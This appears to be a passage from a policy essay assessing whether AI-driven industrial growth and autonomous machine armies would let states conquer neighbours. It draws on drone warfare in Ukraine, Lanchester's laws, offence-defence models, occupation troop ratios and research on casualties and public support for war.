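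Electricity may matter even more, since Binder expects it to be among the slowest things to expand. China added about 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, more than eight times the 51 gigawatts added in the United States, according to RUSI. China's lead in new industrial robots is about as large. With yearly doubling, the United States would need a head start of about three years to make up an eightfold difference. The two countries are much closer in total industry, so the United States could catch up sooner by moving workers and equipment into making robots and building power stations.

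Urbanski also repeats an estimate that China's civilian drone factories could make nearly a billion armed drones a year on command. This is hard to believe, since Denain and Rivière's highest figure for the whole world at the end of 2030 is 500 million a year.

His claim that America's lead in AI has "evaporated" also looks too strong. He relies on Stanford University's AI Index, which found almost no gap between American and Chinese models. But on the index kept by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in September 2026. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the best open model (one anyone can download and run on their own computers) in the comparison it cited, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). The 12-point gap is substantial, but it doesn't convert directly into a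 lead in months, and a model that scores well on written tests can't necessarily run a steelworks.

Open models could still shorten America's head start. Once an open model was good enough to run factories, China and many other countries could use it, even if American companies had something better. If open models reached that level six months after an American company's model did, yearly doubling would give the United States only a 1.4-fold advantage, less than China's present advantage in many of the industries that matter.

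Chips might give the United States a more lasting advantage. Export controls keep the newest Nvidia chips from Chinese AI companies, and a copied model is of limited use without enough chips to run it. If Binder's central estimate of how much computing robots need is right, China might be able to make or buy enough chips. If robots needed 100 times as much, a shortage could hold China back for years despite its factories and power stations.

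The United States is also ahead in the software that lets machines act without a driver or pilot. Urbanski credits Waymo and Tesla with much of that lead. He notes that China's army has not fought a war since 1979, but thinks China could buy battlefield data from Russia, which needs Chinese parts for its drones. Neither country yet has robots ready for this kind of economy. AI robots still fail nine out of ten everyday tasks, according to Stanford.

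On present evidence, neither the United States nor China seems likely to get so far ahead that the other could not resist it. That would change if the United States gained a long lead in AI that China could not copy, or if China had an industrial explosion that the United States was slow to match.

### Would authoritarian governments grow faster?

Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but still expand their industry fastest. Binder's figures show how this might happen. If plants run round the clock, he expects output to double every 1.2 years when people consume none of it, and every 2.2 years when they consume part of it. Over five years, an economy that consumed none of its output would grow 18-fold, while one that consumed part of it would grow about fivefold.

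If a democracy starts two years before an authoritarian state of the same size, and its people keep consuming part of the output, the democracy will be 1.9 times as large when the authoritarian state starts. If the authoritarian government then reinvests all of its output, it will catch up in about 2.4 years.

No government could reduce consumption to nothing, so the real difference would be smaller. A democracy could also reinvest more without making anyone poorer. If people consumed four fifths of output at the start and their consumption then stayed constant, it would be only a fifth of output once output had quadrupled. It would be hard to persuade voters to accept the same living standard during that growth, but they might do so if they feared an attack, as Americans accepted a halt to car production in 1942.

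Authoritarian governments also waste investment. Officials who fear punishment may hide bad news and may not dare to cancel a ruler's favourite project. The fast growth Binder describes depends on industries expanding in the right proportions, so a state that built too many robot factories and too few power stations could lose much of its advantage. AI could help planners avoid such mistakes if the ruler followed its advice.

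### Small states with money and energy

Norway and Abu Dhabi each have few people, plenty of energy and state funds worth more than $1 trillion, so they could gain more power from a machine army than most states could.

Suppose one of them bought $1 trillion of automated factories, power stations and robots that doubled every year. Davidson puts the world's productive buildings and equipment at about $400 trillion, roughly four times its yearly output. The small state would need almost nine years to match that, and the rest of the world would keep growing. But at the same ratio, a neighbour with an economy of $1 trillion would have only about $4 trillion of buildings and equipment, which the small state could match in two years if the neighbour's economy didn't grow.

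The small state would first have to buy the robots, chips and magnets, mostly from China, the United States and their trading partners. These suppliers could refuse to sell, or stop supplying spare parts if the state threatened its neighbour. No foreign company could switch off an open model the state had downloaded, but the state would still need foreign parts until it could make its own chips, motors and magnets, which would be especially hard for a country with little industry. Until then, it could probably build a dangerous force only if at least one major industrial power was willing to supply it.

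## Would a larger machine force win wars and hold territory?

A state with several times as many weapons as its neighbour would probably win most battles if its machines could find their targets and the neighbour had too few weapons to cover its border. It could also bombard the neighbour's cities for as long as its factories could replace the weapons it used. Ruling millions of hostile people afterwards would be much harder, because much of the work has to be done in person in every town, and robots can't yet do it.

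### Lanchester's laws

The usual argument for numbers comes from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who published equations in 1916 for how two forces wear each other down. Let A and B be the number of weapons on each side. Each weapon on the first side destroys *a* enemy weapons a day, and each weapon on the second side destroys *b*. If everyone can see and aim at the enemy, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting:

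dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Dividing one equation by the other gives aA dA = bB dB, so aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. Under this result, known as Lanchester's square law, the first side wins if aA² is larger than bB² at the start.

If 2,000 weapons fight 1,000 equally good ones to the end, the larger side wins with √(2,000² − 1,000²), or about 1,732, left. It loses only 268 because it has twice as many weapons shooting, while the enemy must spread its fire over twice as many targets. The smaller side would need weapons four times as effective to fight on equal terms. If output doubled every year, a two-year head start would give one side four times as many weapons, and the other side would need weapons 16 times as effective.

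Numbers matter less when weapons fire blindly into an area, because a larger force also gives the enemy more to hit. Losses then depend on the product of the two forces' sizes, A and B, and aA − bB stays constant, where a and b are the effectiveness of each side's weapons. Under this linear law, 2,000 weapons would beat 1,000 equally effective ones with 1,000 left, and the smaller side would need weapons only twice as effective to match the larger side. The same law applies when fighters meet one at a time.

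Most attack drones don't fit the square law because they fly into their targets, so each can destroy only one. If one flight in five succeeded, 5,000 drones would destroy about 1,000 vehicles and 10,000 would destroy about 2,000. The square law would fit machines that survive to attack again, such as gun turrets or drones that drop bombs and fly home.

Numbers matter more when the target has air defences. Wayne Hughes, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, worked out equations for missile battles between warships, in which defences stop a certain number of missiles from each salvo and the rest get through. If a city's defences could shoot down 500 drones a night, an attack by 600 would score 100 hits, but an attack by 1,200 would score 700. Davis (2025) uses both Lanchester's and Hughes's equations in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* to argue that cheap drones have created a "mass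 effect" that changes how armies should concentrate their forces.

Lanchester's equations describe real battles poorly. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes fitted them to daily records of Kursk and the Ardennes, two of the largest battles of the Second World War, and found that none of the basic versions fitted well. Robert Helmbold, a military analyst who studied battles back to 1600, found that the ratio of forces did not reliably predict the winner. Armies rarely use all their weapons at once, and commanders usually retreat before they lose everything. Some analysts compromise by raising numbers to the power of 1.5 instead of 2, which makes a two-to-one advantage worth about 2.8 instead of 4.

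### Skill and cover

The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Military Power* (2004) that how an army uses its forces matters more than their size. He found that simple measures of size and strength predicted the winners of twentieth-century wars little better than a coin toss. Armies did better if they had mastered methods developed in the First World War for surviving modern firepower. Under these methods, soldiers spread out, use cover and move in small groups while others fire to stop the enemy from firing back. Defenders also arrange their positions in a zone many kilometres deep and keep reserves behind them.

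An army that does this well offers few targets, so extra enemy guns have little to shoot at. One of Biddle's cases is Operation Goodwood in July 1944, when more than 1,000 British tanks attacked after a huge air bombardment and failed to break through a deep German defence.

Biddle's finding might matter less for a machine force, because machines could acquire skill much faster than soldiers. An army needs years to train people in these methods, but a government with one program that used cover well could copy it into a million drones overnight. Every copy would have the same faults, though, so an enemy who found a way to fool one drone could use it against all of them.

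### Have drones transformed war?

In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Calcara, Gilli and colleagues rejected three common claims about drones: that they favour the attacker, let weak states match strong ones, and make close combat unnecessary. They examined the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, which enthusiasts had cited as proof of a revolution in warfare. They found that air defences and jamming could defeat drones, that drones needed expensive support and skilled crews, and that ground troops could still hide.

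They studied only drones weighing more than 600 kilograms, such as the Turkish TB2, which fly for many hours at medium altitude. Evidence from Ukraine supports their findings for drones of this size. A Ukrainian pilot quoted by Lawfare, a website on law and security, estimated a 90 per cent chance that Russian air defences would shoot down an American Gray Eagle. But a quadcopter costs a few hundred dollars, so an army can afford to lose most of the ones it sends.

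Small drones have done much more to change how armies fight. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington research institute, argues that developments in Ukraine together amount to a "revolution in military affairs", meaning a structural change in warfare. Its case is good, since armies there have had to change how they move, hide and bring up supplies. But drones can transform war without making conquest easier, as machine guns did.

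### Casualties and ground gained in Ukraine

Drones caused about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in September 2026 (32,739 of 46,230), according to Ukrainian figures in the Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026). Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, put their share of battlefield strikes at over 95 per cent (Thomas, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026). Outsiders cannot verify the casualty figures. Ukrainian units must submit video of each hit, but hits earn them points they can exchange for equipment, so they have a reason to claim as many as possible.

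So far, this firepower has mostly helped defenders. Drone operators can see and strike most things that move within about 20 kilometres of the front, so Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults. It tried more armoured attacks in November 2026, hoping to use the autumn weather to move vehicles forward quickly, but gained little.

The Institute for the Study of War, an American organisation that maps the front, calculated that Russia gained a net 19.89 square kilometres in November 2026. Ukraine counted 68,104 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded that month, its highest monthly figure of the war. The institute's estimate was 3,424 casualties per square kilometre, according to Факти ICTV's *Скільки території окупувала Росія у листопаді 2026 року* (2026). That figure overstates the losses needed to advance, because it counts only the net gain. Russian troops captured or consolidated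 their hold on about 197 square kilometres and lost ground elsewhere. Dividing by the 197 square kilometres gives about 350 casualties for each, which is still very high.

Russian progress has also slowed, to an average of about 10.5 square kilometres a month from May, compared with hundreds a month in 2024 and 2025, according to Arab News' *Russian gains in Ukraine restricted in November*. Infobae's *Rusia tuvo un avance mínimo en Ucrania durante noviembre* (2026) reported President Zelensky's claim that one Ukrainian operation had retaken 875 square kilometres since January. If he is right, that is roughly 80 square kilometres a month, which is faster than Russia's advance since May but far too slow to conquer a country.

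Hiding still works, as Biddle would expect. A soldier writing in War on the Rocks, an American website on military affairs, concluded that "being seen kills faster than being outgunned". He describes six riflemen who held out for ten days against a Russian assault near Kotlyne and inflicted dozens of casualties. They fought from two holes dug into a tree line, and a drone brought them ammunition and water.

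The war in Ukraine is a poor test of what a much larger machine force could do, because both armies have huge numbers of drones. CNAS (2024), another Washington research institute, noted that each side also copies the other's inventions quickly, so neither has gained a decisive advantage. If one side had many times as many drones as the other, it might be able to find and kill the other's drone pilots and cut off supplies to its forward positions, so that the 20-kilometre zone stopped only the weaker army from moving.

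Other recent wars have been more one-sided, but drones and missiles haven't taken land by themselves. Azerbaijan's drones destroyed many Armenian vehicles in 2020, but infantry captured the hill town of Shusha. American forces carried out 900 strikes in the first 12 hours of their 2026 campaign against Iran, according to the Institute for Economics and Peace's website, Vision of Humanity. Strikes on that scale can destroy an army's bases and command posts, but the attacker still has to send soldiers or machines across the border to hold territory.

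### Jamming and interceptors

Jamming is one of the cheapest ways to stop small drones, because most of them depend on a radio link to a pilot. Both armies now also use drones that trail a thin glass fibre, which carries the pilot's commands without radio. These had become standard in the most dangerous areas by early 2026, according to JLW Newsletter's *Modern Warfare*, a minor source. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag on trees.

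An autonomous drone can make its final attack without a fibre or radio link. Vision of Humanity reports that Ukraine's Saker Scout can recognise 64 kinds of military equipment and continue an attack after losing its signal, and that Russia's V2U finds targets without an operator. Autonomy would also help a state with a large industry use more of its drones, because each one in the air would no longer need its own pilot.

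Defenders would still have guns, nets and interceptor drones. An interceptor costing a few thousand dollars can bring down a Shahed that costs about ten times as much. Against a $500 quadcopter, though, the defender spends more than the attacker even when the interceptor works. American forces have had counter-drone weapons for years but too few of them, according to CNAS (2025).

In Marginal Revolution's *Austin Vernon on drones (from my email)* (2024), Vernon expects better targeting, interceptors and specialised parts to favour whoever has "true factories", if designs stop changing so fast. While designs are still changing quickly, a small workshop that updates its drones every week may be more useful than a huge plant that makes last month's model.

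### What happens when both sides add forces

The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to take territory compared with holding it. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, show that it can change even when both sides only add more of the same weapons, although many writers assume that it depends on the types of weapons each side has. Adding more weapons helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

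The invasion model has a front with ten places where the attacker might break through. The defender doesn't know which places the attacker will choose, so it spreads its force evenly. The attacker can usefully fit one unit of force into each place and fills as many places as it can. Each unit of defenders destroys two units of attackers, and any attackers left over get through. The table gives the results for an attacker as large as the defender and for one four times as large.

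| Defender's total force | Defenders at each place | Gets through if the attacker is equal | Gets through if the attacker is four times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

When both forces are small, the defender is weak everywhere, and growth on both sides lets the attacker break through in more places until the defender has enough forces to hold every place. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of France in 1940. Its fortified Maginot Line covered only part of its border, and Germany attacked around it. If both countries had been able to spend twice as much, France might have closed the gap, and Garfinkel and Dafoe think the extra spending would have favoured the defence.

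The last row shows where greater numbers stop helping the attacker. Only one attacking unit fits into each place, and half a defending unit can destroy it, so a defender with half a unit at every place can stop an attacker of any size. To do this, the defender needs a total force of N × M ÷ B, where N is the number of places, M is the most units that fit into one place, and B is how many attackers each defender destroys. Here that is 10 × 1 ÷ 2, or 5 units.

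But the model covers only one round of fighting. In the last row, the first unit of attackers and the half-unit of defenders destroy each other, so a second wave would get through unless the defender had sent reinforcements. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that extra rounds would not usually change the overall pattern, but they had not studied this in depth. Extra rounds matter a great deal for a machine force, because a commander could keep sending machines after losses that would make a human army refuse to go on. If the attacker could replace its losses faster than the defender could, it might eventually break through a front that is secure in the model.

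### Drone swarms

Missile defence seems to favour the attacker more and more as both sides grow. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a simple model in which the number of hits is Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A), where A is the number of attacking missiles, D is the number of interceptors, P is the chance that an interceptor works, and Q is the chance that an unintercepted missile hits its target. If every unintercepted missile hits and each interceptor works 70 per cent of the time, 9 missiles get through when 100 face 200 interceptors, and 90 get through when 1,000 face 2,000. To reverse this, the defender might need an unbroken wall of interceptors, which would probably get in one another's way.

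Drones may improve the defender's chances, because they can hover over an area, coordinate their movements and attack several targets in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore think it "plausible but far from certain" that large numbers of drones would eventually favour the defender. Nobody has tested this in battle. In a Chinese test in 2022, dozens of drones found their way through a bamboo forest, but The Cipher Brief, a security website, pointed out that nobody was trying to stop them.

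Drones could delay the point at which the defender benefits. A ground army must cross the border somewhere, but drones can fly over the border and attack any power station, depot or bridge within range. If that gave the attacker 1,000 possible targets instead of 10, the defender in the model would need 500 units instead of 5 to protect them all. Small drones can also gather more densely than tanks without blocking a road or making one easy target for artillery. If ten times as many could usefully attack each place, the number of units the defender needs would rise another tenfold. *Swords and Shields* describes radar-hunting drones as mainly offensive weapons, and these could also reduce the number of attackers each defender destroys.

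Other changes could help the defender sooner. Fixed guns can be cheaper and more powerful than flying ones because they don't have to carry a battery or lift their own weight. Unlike fixed guns, defensive drones can move to the place under attack. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone could cover 30 kilometres in 18 minutes, so the defender could keep a reserve instead of spreading everything evenly. The model also assumes that the attacker can gather its forces secretly, which is difficult when drones watch the whole front.

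This suggests that a race to build machines might start to favour the defender fairly early along a land border, but much later, or never, in protecting its cities. The race could then make invasion harder while making bombardment easier. A government with more drones might hope to bomb its neighbour into surrender. The danger would be greatest while the neighbour still had few weapons, which is also when a head start would give the largest advantage shown in the table.

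### Ruling forty million people

Ruling a population takes more than defeating the army that protected it. An occupier has to keep roads open, protect officials, find weapons, stop attacks and persuade or force people to obey.

James Quinlivan, an analyst at RAND, argued that the number of troops needed for this depends on the number of inhabitants and hardly at all on the number of guerrillas. Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, compared past cases:

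| Place | Police and troops per 1,000 people |
|---|---|
| Germany, American zone after 1945 | 2.2 |
| United States, ordinary police | 2.3 |
| Punjab, India, during the Sikh insurgency | 5.7 |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 |
| Malaya, 1952 | about 20 |
| Northern Ireland | about 20 |

Planners often use the highest figure as a rule of thumb, which means 800,000 troops and police for a country of 40 million people. That is somewhat more than the about 700,000 soldiers Vladimir Putin said in September 2025 were fighting in Ukraine. A border province of 2 million would need only 40,000, which many states could provide without robots.

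The rule is rough. Quinlivan called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive", and McGrath's *Troop Density*, a historical study for the US Army, found some of the assumptions behind the figure questionable. A later statistical estimate from past counterinsurgencies put the chance of success at 50 per cent with 16 troops per 1,000 people and 75 per cent with 40. For a population of 40 million, those ratios would mean 640,000 and 1.6 million troops.

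Still, governments have run into trouble when they ignored the rule. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, General Eric Shinseki, the US Army's chief of staff, told Congress that the occupation would need "several hundred thousand" troops, as the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016) recounts. Quinlivan updated his analysis to cover Iraq and estimated that 25 million Iraqis would require 500,000 foreign troops. The United States sent far fewer and soon faced a large insurgency, though it made other serious mistakes, including disbanding the Iraqi army.

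A human army also needs far more soldiers than it deploys. Quinlivan calculated that if a fifth of an army is abroad on six-month tours, each soldier gets two years at home between tours. At that rate, keeping 800,000 soldiers in place would take an army of 4 million. Robots need repairs but no home leave, so an occupier with enough good ones could do without most of these extra troops.

Robots could do some of the work of holding territory. Cameras and drones could watch streets, borders and railways day and night. Armed machines, supplied by driverless lorries, could guard bridges and power stations. AI might be better than most foreign soldiers at talking to local people, because it could speak their language fluently.

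It would be harder for a machine to search a flat without wrecking it, arrest one person in a crowd, or tell whether a frightened shopkeeper is lying. People also won't risk giving an occupier information unless they believe it can protect them. In Malaya, almost two-thirds of the full-time force that Quinlivan counted were police, many of whom had local knowledge that a foreign army would lack.

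A brutal government might not care about winning trust, and Shulman thinks AI surveillance would let it suppress resistance easily. But brutal campaigns have needed large forces too. Quinlivan noted that India's campaign in Punjab led to hundreds of disappearances and summary executions and still required 115,000 troops and police. India did not have modern AI, so this is weak evidence against Shulman, but it suggests that fear alone was not enough to suppress resistance there.

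More recently, in Gaza, an Israeli system called Lavender flagged about 37,000 people as possible militants, and analysts reportedly spent about 20 seconds checking each recommendation, according to Vision of Humanity. At that pace, one analyst could check the whole list in about 206 hours. AI could therefore list suspects far faster than any police force, but such quick checks give little reason to trust the list. Even with its surveillance, Israel sent tens of thousands of soldiers into Gaza and had to fight there for years.

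An occupier could avoid some of these problems by recruiting local police, leaving a friendly government in charge, or driving the inhabitants out. Expelling them would be a crime, but conquerors have done it many times. One of the few obstacles is that soldiers may refuse to carry out the order, and machines that obeyed any order would remove it.

### What robots can do today

Ukraine has gone furthest in replacing soldiers with machines. Its brigades use ground robots to carry supplies, lay mines and bring back the wounded. In December 2024, one brigade reported that it had attacked a Russian position near Lyptsi with ground robots and drones and no infantry. *Ukraine Just Ran the First Fully Unmanned Combat Operation* (Carter, 2025) describes a more recent operation as the first of its kind, but the article is a weak source and the attack near Lyptsi casts doubt on the claim. People still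 controlled the machines remotely in these attacks. Holding a trench for weeks is also much harder than clearing it, because somebody has to replace batteries, clean cameras and free tracks from mud.

Andreas Urbanski, the RUSI commentator who thinks China is ahead in machine armies, expects most military robots to scout, clear mines and carry supplies rather than fight. This matches how robots are used in Ukraine. A large force of such robots would still help an attacker, because it would free soldiers for jobs that only people can do.

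General-purpose robots are much less reliable. Stanford found that AI robots fail nine out of ten everyday tasks. An occupying force has to search houses, which involves everyday tasks such as opening cupboards, moving furniture and climbing cluttered stairs. Residents may also try to trip the robots or throw blankets over their cameras, which nobody did in the tests.

These failures are better evidence about when machines could occupy a country than about whether they ever could. A state with millions of robots good enough to drive an industrial explosion would probably also have some that could search a house, but its factories might be ready several years before its occupying force.

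### Transport, energy and communications

Small drones are easy to move in bulk. If each weighed three kilograms with its packaging, a million would weigh 3,000 tonnes and fit into about 150 large lorries. Fried's *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield* estimates that armies in Ukraine use roughly 10,000 drones a day. At that weight, two lorries could carry a day's supply. Larger drones are harder to move, since a million Shaheds at about 200 kilograms each would fill around 10,000 lorries.

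The economist Kenneth Boulding observed in 1962 that states lose military strength with distance from home. Cheap short-range drones make this worse. A quadcopter that can fly 20 kilometres has to start within 20 kilometres of its target, so someone or something must carry it into the area where enemy drones attack. Even if China had a hundred million quadcopters, it could still be unable to fly them across the Taiwan Strait. CNAS (2024) concluded that drones for a war over Taiwan would need much greater range and endurance than most of those used in Ukraine, and would cost more.

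If an occupying force had 800,000 robots that each used 8 kilowatt-hours a day, it would need about 270 megawatts on average, which one medium-sized power station could supply. But the electricity would have to reach thousands of charging points across a hostile country. A resistance group that could not beat an armed robot could cut a cable, burn down a substation or wait for the robot's battery to run out. The occupier could bring generators and batteries, but would then have to guard the lorries that carried them.

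Communications would be a weak point for the same reason. In battle, a drone can finish its attack without a radio link, but a robot at a checkpoint has to compare faces and names with current records, get help with unusual cases and receive new orders. Its own computer could do some of this, but a robot cut off for days would have old information and no supervision. Kasapoglu, who studies drone warfare at the Hudson Institute, argues that armies will need networks that survive jamming and systems that can process battlefield data, as well as more drones. The occupier would have to protect its radio masts, cables and data centres for as long as it stayed, because its opponents would need to break only a few of them to cut off a town's robots.

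## Would leaders be readier to attack if machines did the fighting?

Leaders would probably be somewhat readier to use force if machines did the fighting, especially in small attacks that they could easily call off. In surveys, people support a war less if it needs a draft and more if drones replace soldiers, but the differences are modest. Countries with volunteer armies haven't started more fights than countries with conscripts. There is little direct evidence about wars of conquest, because researchers have mostly asked people about air strikes, terrorists and threatened allies.

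### The casualty argument

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside argue in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that sending soldiers to war is a grave decision, and that voters tend to turn against a war as more soldiers die. A leader who could send autonomous weapons instead would lose one of the main reasons to hesitate. Drones with human pilots already weaken that reason somewhat.

In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) expect that a government with autonomous weapons could invade a much weaker enemy with less opposition at home. They also expect more small clashes between roughly equal sides, and any of these clashes could grow into a larger war.

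Simmons-Edler and colleagues generously assume that autonomous weapons would kill no more civilians than human soldiers do. Total deaths could still rise if wars became more common. If machines halved the deaths in each war but there were three times as many wars, 50% more people would die. Better engineering wouldn't solve this problem, because more capable weapons would let leaders send even fewer soldiers.

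The same researchers also expect weaker states to respond with terrorism and assassination, since they could no longer inflict casualties on the battlefield. This partly weakens the casualty argument, because voters who expected bombs in their own cities might like a machine war no better than an ordinary one.

### What holds leaders back now

Soldiers' deaths are only one of the things that make a war hard to start or continue.

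| Restraint | How it works today | What a machine force would change |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Families, friends and other voters turn against the war | Few soldiers would die, but enemy missiles could still kill civilians |
| Conscription | People who might have to fight, and their parents, object | The government would need few recruits or none |
| Taxes | Citizens pay for the war | Automated factories could supply much of what the war needs |
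| Refusal | Soldiers can mutiny, desert or reject an order | Machines would obey, if their makers had built them well |
| Public attention | Soldiers and reporters describe what they see | Fewer people would witness the fighting |

These restraints would weaken at different times. Deaths would start to fall as soon as robots took over the most dangerous jobs, as they are already doing in Ukraine. Taxes would matter less only once the autonomous sector became a large part of the economy.

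Soldiers have rarely prevented a war by refusing to fight, but their refusal has stopped armies from attacking. In 1917, after a disastrous offensive, soldiers mutinied in nearly half of France's infantry divisions. Many were willing to defend their trenches but not to attack again, and their new commander, Philippe Pétain, put off large offensives. A general commanding machines could keep attacking until the machines ran out.

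The loss of witnesses might mislead leaders as well as the public. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that battlefield failures would be harder to see with few people there. A president who heard only from the machines' makers and commanders could believe an invasion was going well long after it had failed.

### Caverley's theory

In *Democratic Militarism* (2014), the political scientist Jonathan Caverley blames voters for many of the wars that democracies choose to fight. He argues that the voter with the middle income, whose vote usually decides between two policies, will support more force if machines and firepower replace soldiers and richer people pay most of the bill.

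Suppose a country has three voters, and winning a war is worth 6 to each of them. The war costs 30, which the government raises with a 10 per cent income tax. If the war also needs soldiers, the risk of having to fight is as bad for each voter as paying another 3 in tax.

| Voter | Income | Tax | Net gain if machines fight | Net gain if people fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 20 | 2 | +4 | +1 |
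| Middle | 40 | 4 | +2 | −1 |
| Richest | 240 | 24 | −18 | −21 |

If machines do the fighting, two of the three voters support war, even though it costs 30 and brings benefits worth only 18. If people have to fight, the middle voter opposes the war, and it no longer has a majority. The result also depends on unequal incomes. If all three earned 100, each would pay 10 for something worth 6, and nobody would vote for war.

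Caverley's main cases are Britain as it extended the vote in the nineteenth century, the United States in Vietnam, and Israel in southern Lebanon, but he also describes France's war in Algeria. Between 1955 and 1957, France increased its forces there from 180,000 to 450,000 and its yearly spending on the war from $137 million to $1.1 billion, so spending per soldier more than tripled. The government sent conscripts but kept them away from most of the fighting and exempted much of the middle class. In September 1957, 51 per cent of French people named Algeria as the country's most important problem, but only 9 per cent said it was the most important for themselves and their families.

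An American poll from 1967 suggests that people also care about deaths that don't affect their own lives. Only 44 per cent said the Vietnam War had affected their lives, and those people mentioned inflation more often than casualties. But when asked what troubled them most about the war, 31 per cent of people mentioned casualties or killing and only 7 per cent mentioned its rising cost. A machine force might therefore reduce opposition even among people who would never have had to fight.

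Political scientists who reviewed Caverley's book in Lake, Coyne and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 12*, were impressed but doubtful. David Lake points out that the theory it builds on has had little success in explaining ordinary taxes and spending, partly because rich people influence politics in ways other than voting. Elizabeth Saunders adds that most voters pay little attention to foreign policy and often follow their leaders' views. She thinks voters who are shielded from the costs of war are more likely to let a leader go to war than to push for one.

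Even this weaker version would matter for conquest. If voters merely stopped objecting, a leader who already wanted a neighbour's land would be freer to attack, though this wouldn't make other leaders want land.

Full automation could strengthen Caverley's effect or reverse it. If a few people owned nearly all the machines and paid nearly all the taxes, a war would cost most voters almost nothing. If instead people had lost their jobs and lived on equal payments from the output of state-owned factories, every drone would reduce everyone's income, and the middle voter might become much more careful about starting wars.

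### Conscription and support for war

If people oppose wars because they fear having to fight, a draft should make wars less popular. In *Drafting Support for War*, Horowitz and Levendusky (2011) tested this with a survey experiment, giving randomly chosen groups of Americans different versions of a story and comparing their answers. Support for a war fell when the war required a draft, mainly because people thought about the risk to themselves. The result held in several settings.

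Douglas Kriner and Francis Shen found a more complicated pattern in two similar surveys, summarised in Peace Science Digest's *Military Draft, Inequality, and War Support*. In 2011, respondents read about a threatened North Korean invasion of South Korea, and a draft clearly reduced support for war only among Democrats. In 2014, respondents read about a terrorist attack on an American base, and a draft reduced support in both parties. Democrats' support rose again when they were told that the draft would share the sacrifice fairly. People therefore cared about fairness as well as danger, and a war that put no citizens at the front would raise neither concern.

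Votes in a legislature are better evidence than survey answers because they have consequences. The economist Eoin McGuirk and his colleagues studied votes on conscription in the US Congress during the two world wars, Korea and Vietnam. They compared politicians who had draft-age sons with those who had daughters of the same age. A child's sex is a matter of chance, so the comparison works much like a randomised medical trial. According to Tufts Now's *How personal interest sways politicians' votes* (2024), politicians voted for the pro-war side about 58 per cent of the time on average, and having a draft-age son reduced support for the draft by 7 to 11 percentage points.

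That is a large effect on one member, but it would be small across a whole legislature. If a fifth of the members had sons of draft age, removing the danger to those sons would add only about 1.4 to 2.2 points to the pro-war vote. This could still decide a close vote, such as the one in August 1941, when the House of Representatives extended the draft by 203 votes to 202. These votes were about raising soldiers, though, and members who supported a war might still have voted against sending their own sons.

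Governments also seem to care which soldiers die. Atkinson et al. found that Vietnam War death rates were 32 per cent higher in American counties where elections weren't close than in counties where they were. In late 1969 a lottery replaced the old draft system, which had let the government protect voters it needed. Casualties then fell sharply as the army changed its strategy, and the gap between the counties disappeared. The United States had already begun to withdraw troops that year, so the lottery was probably not the only cause of the fall. But the earlier gap suggests that leaders dislike casualties most when they could lose them an election.

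### Do countries with conscripts start fewer fights?

If conscription restrained leaders strongly, countries with a draft should start fewer fights. Margulies (2024), in *Drafting restraint*, looked for this pattern in 177 countries between 1816 and 2011. He counted the military disputes each country started, including threats, shows of force and attacks, and controlled for factors such as number of neighbours and recent wars.

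Conscription didn't reduce the number of disputes, even among democracies. His model puts the United States' chance of starting a dispute involving force in 2011 at 22 per cent with a volunteer army and 24.5 per cent with a draft. Both figures are uncertain by more than ten points either way, so the difference between them is well within the margin of error.

One explanation is that most drafts affect few people. Denmark, for example, conscripts only about 6.5 per cent of the men in each age group. Countries that expect a war are also more likely to introduce conscription, which would hide some of its restraining effect.

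Margulies also found that countries with a larger share of their population in the armed forces started more disputes. A large army means more families have a member at risk, which should make leaders cautious, but it also gives leaders more power to attack. The added power may outweigh the caution, or countries that are threatened or aggressive may keep larger armies. A machine force would give leaders the power of a large army without putting those family members at risk.

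His study is weaker evidence against the casualty argument than it first appears, because he compared two kinds of human army, and volunteers die in wars just as conscripts do. No country in his data could fight a large war without putting many of its own people in danger.

### Surveys about drones

Drones are a closer comparison. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warns in *Armed UAV in conflict escalation and inter-state crisis* (2023) that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force by making it seem less risky. Walsh and Schulzke (2015), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, measured how much this affects public opinion.

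More than 3,000 Americans took part in the experiment, recruited through an Amazon website that pays people for small online tasks. Each person read about an imaginary conflict in which the United States would use drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops. The aim also varied between fighting terrorists, protecting civilians, restraining an aggressive country and helping an allied government against a military threat within its own country.

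Drones increased support for all four aims, but Walsh and Schulzke call the increase "fairly small". It was about as large as the difference in support between men and women, and support also depended heavily on the war's aim. Using drones might create a majority for an attack that 48 per cent of voters would support with soldiers, but almost certainly not for one that only 30 per cent would.

The experiment may understate the effect of a machine force, because its drones could only carry out strikes. People who want a government overthrown may prefer ground troops simply because they expect air strikes to fail. A machine force that could also take and hold a city would offer low casualties and a better chance of winning. The better chance of winning could matter more, since Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler argued in 2009 that Americans will accept many deaths in a war they expect to win.

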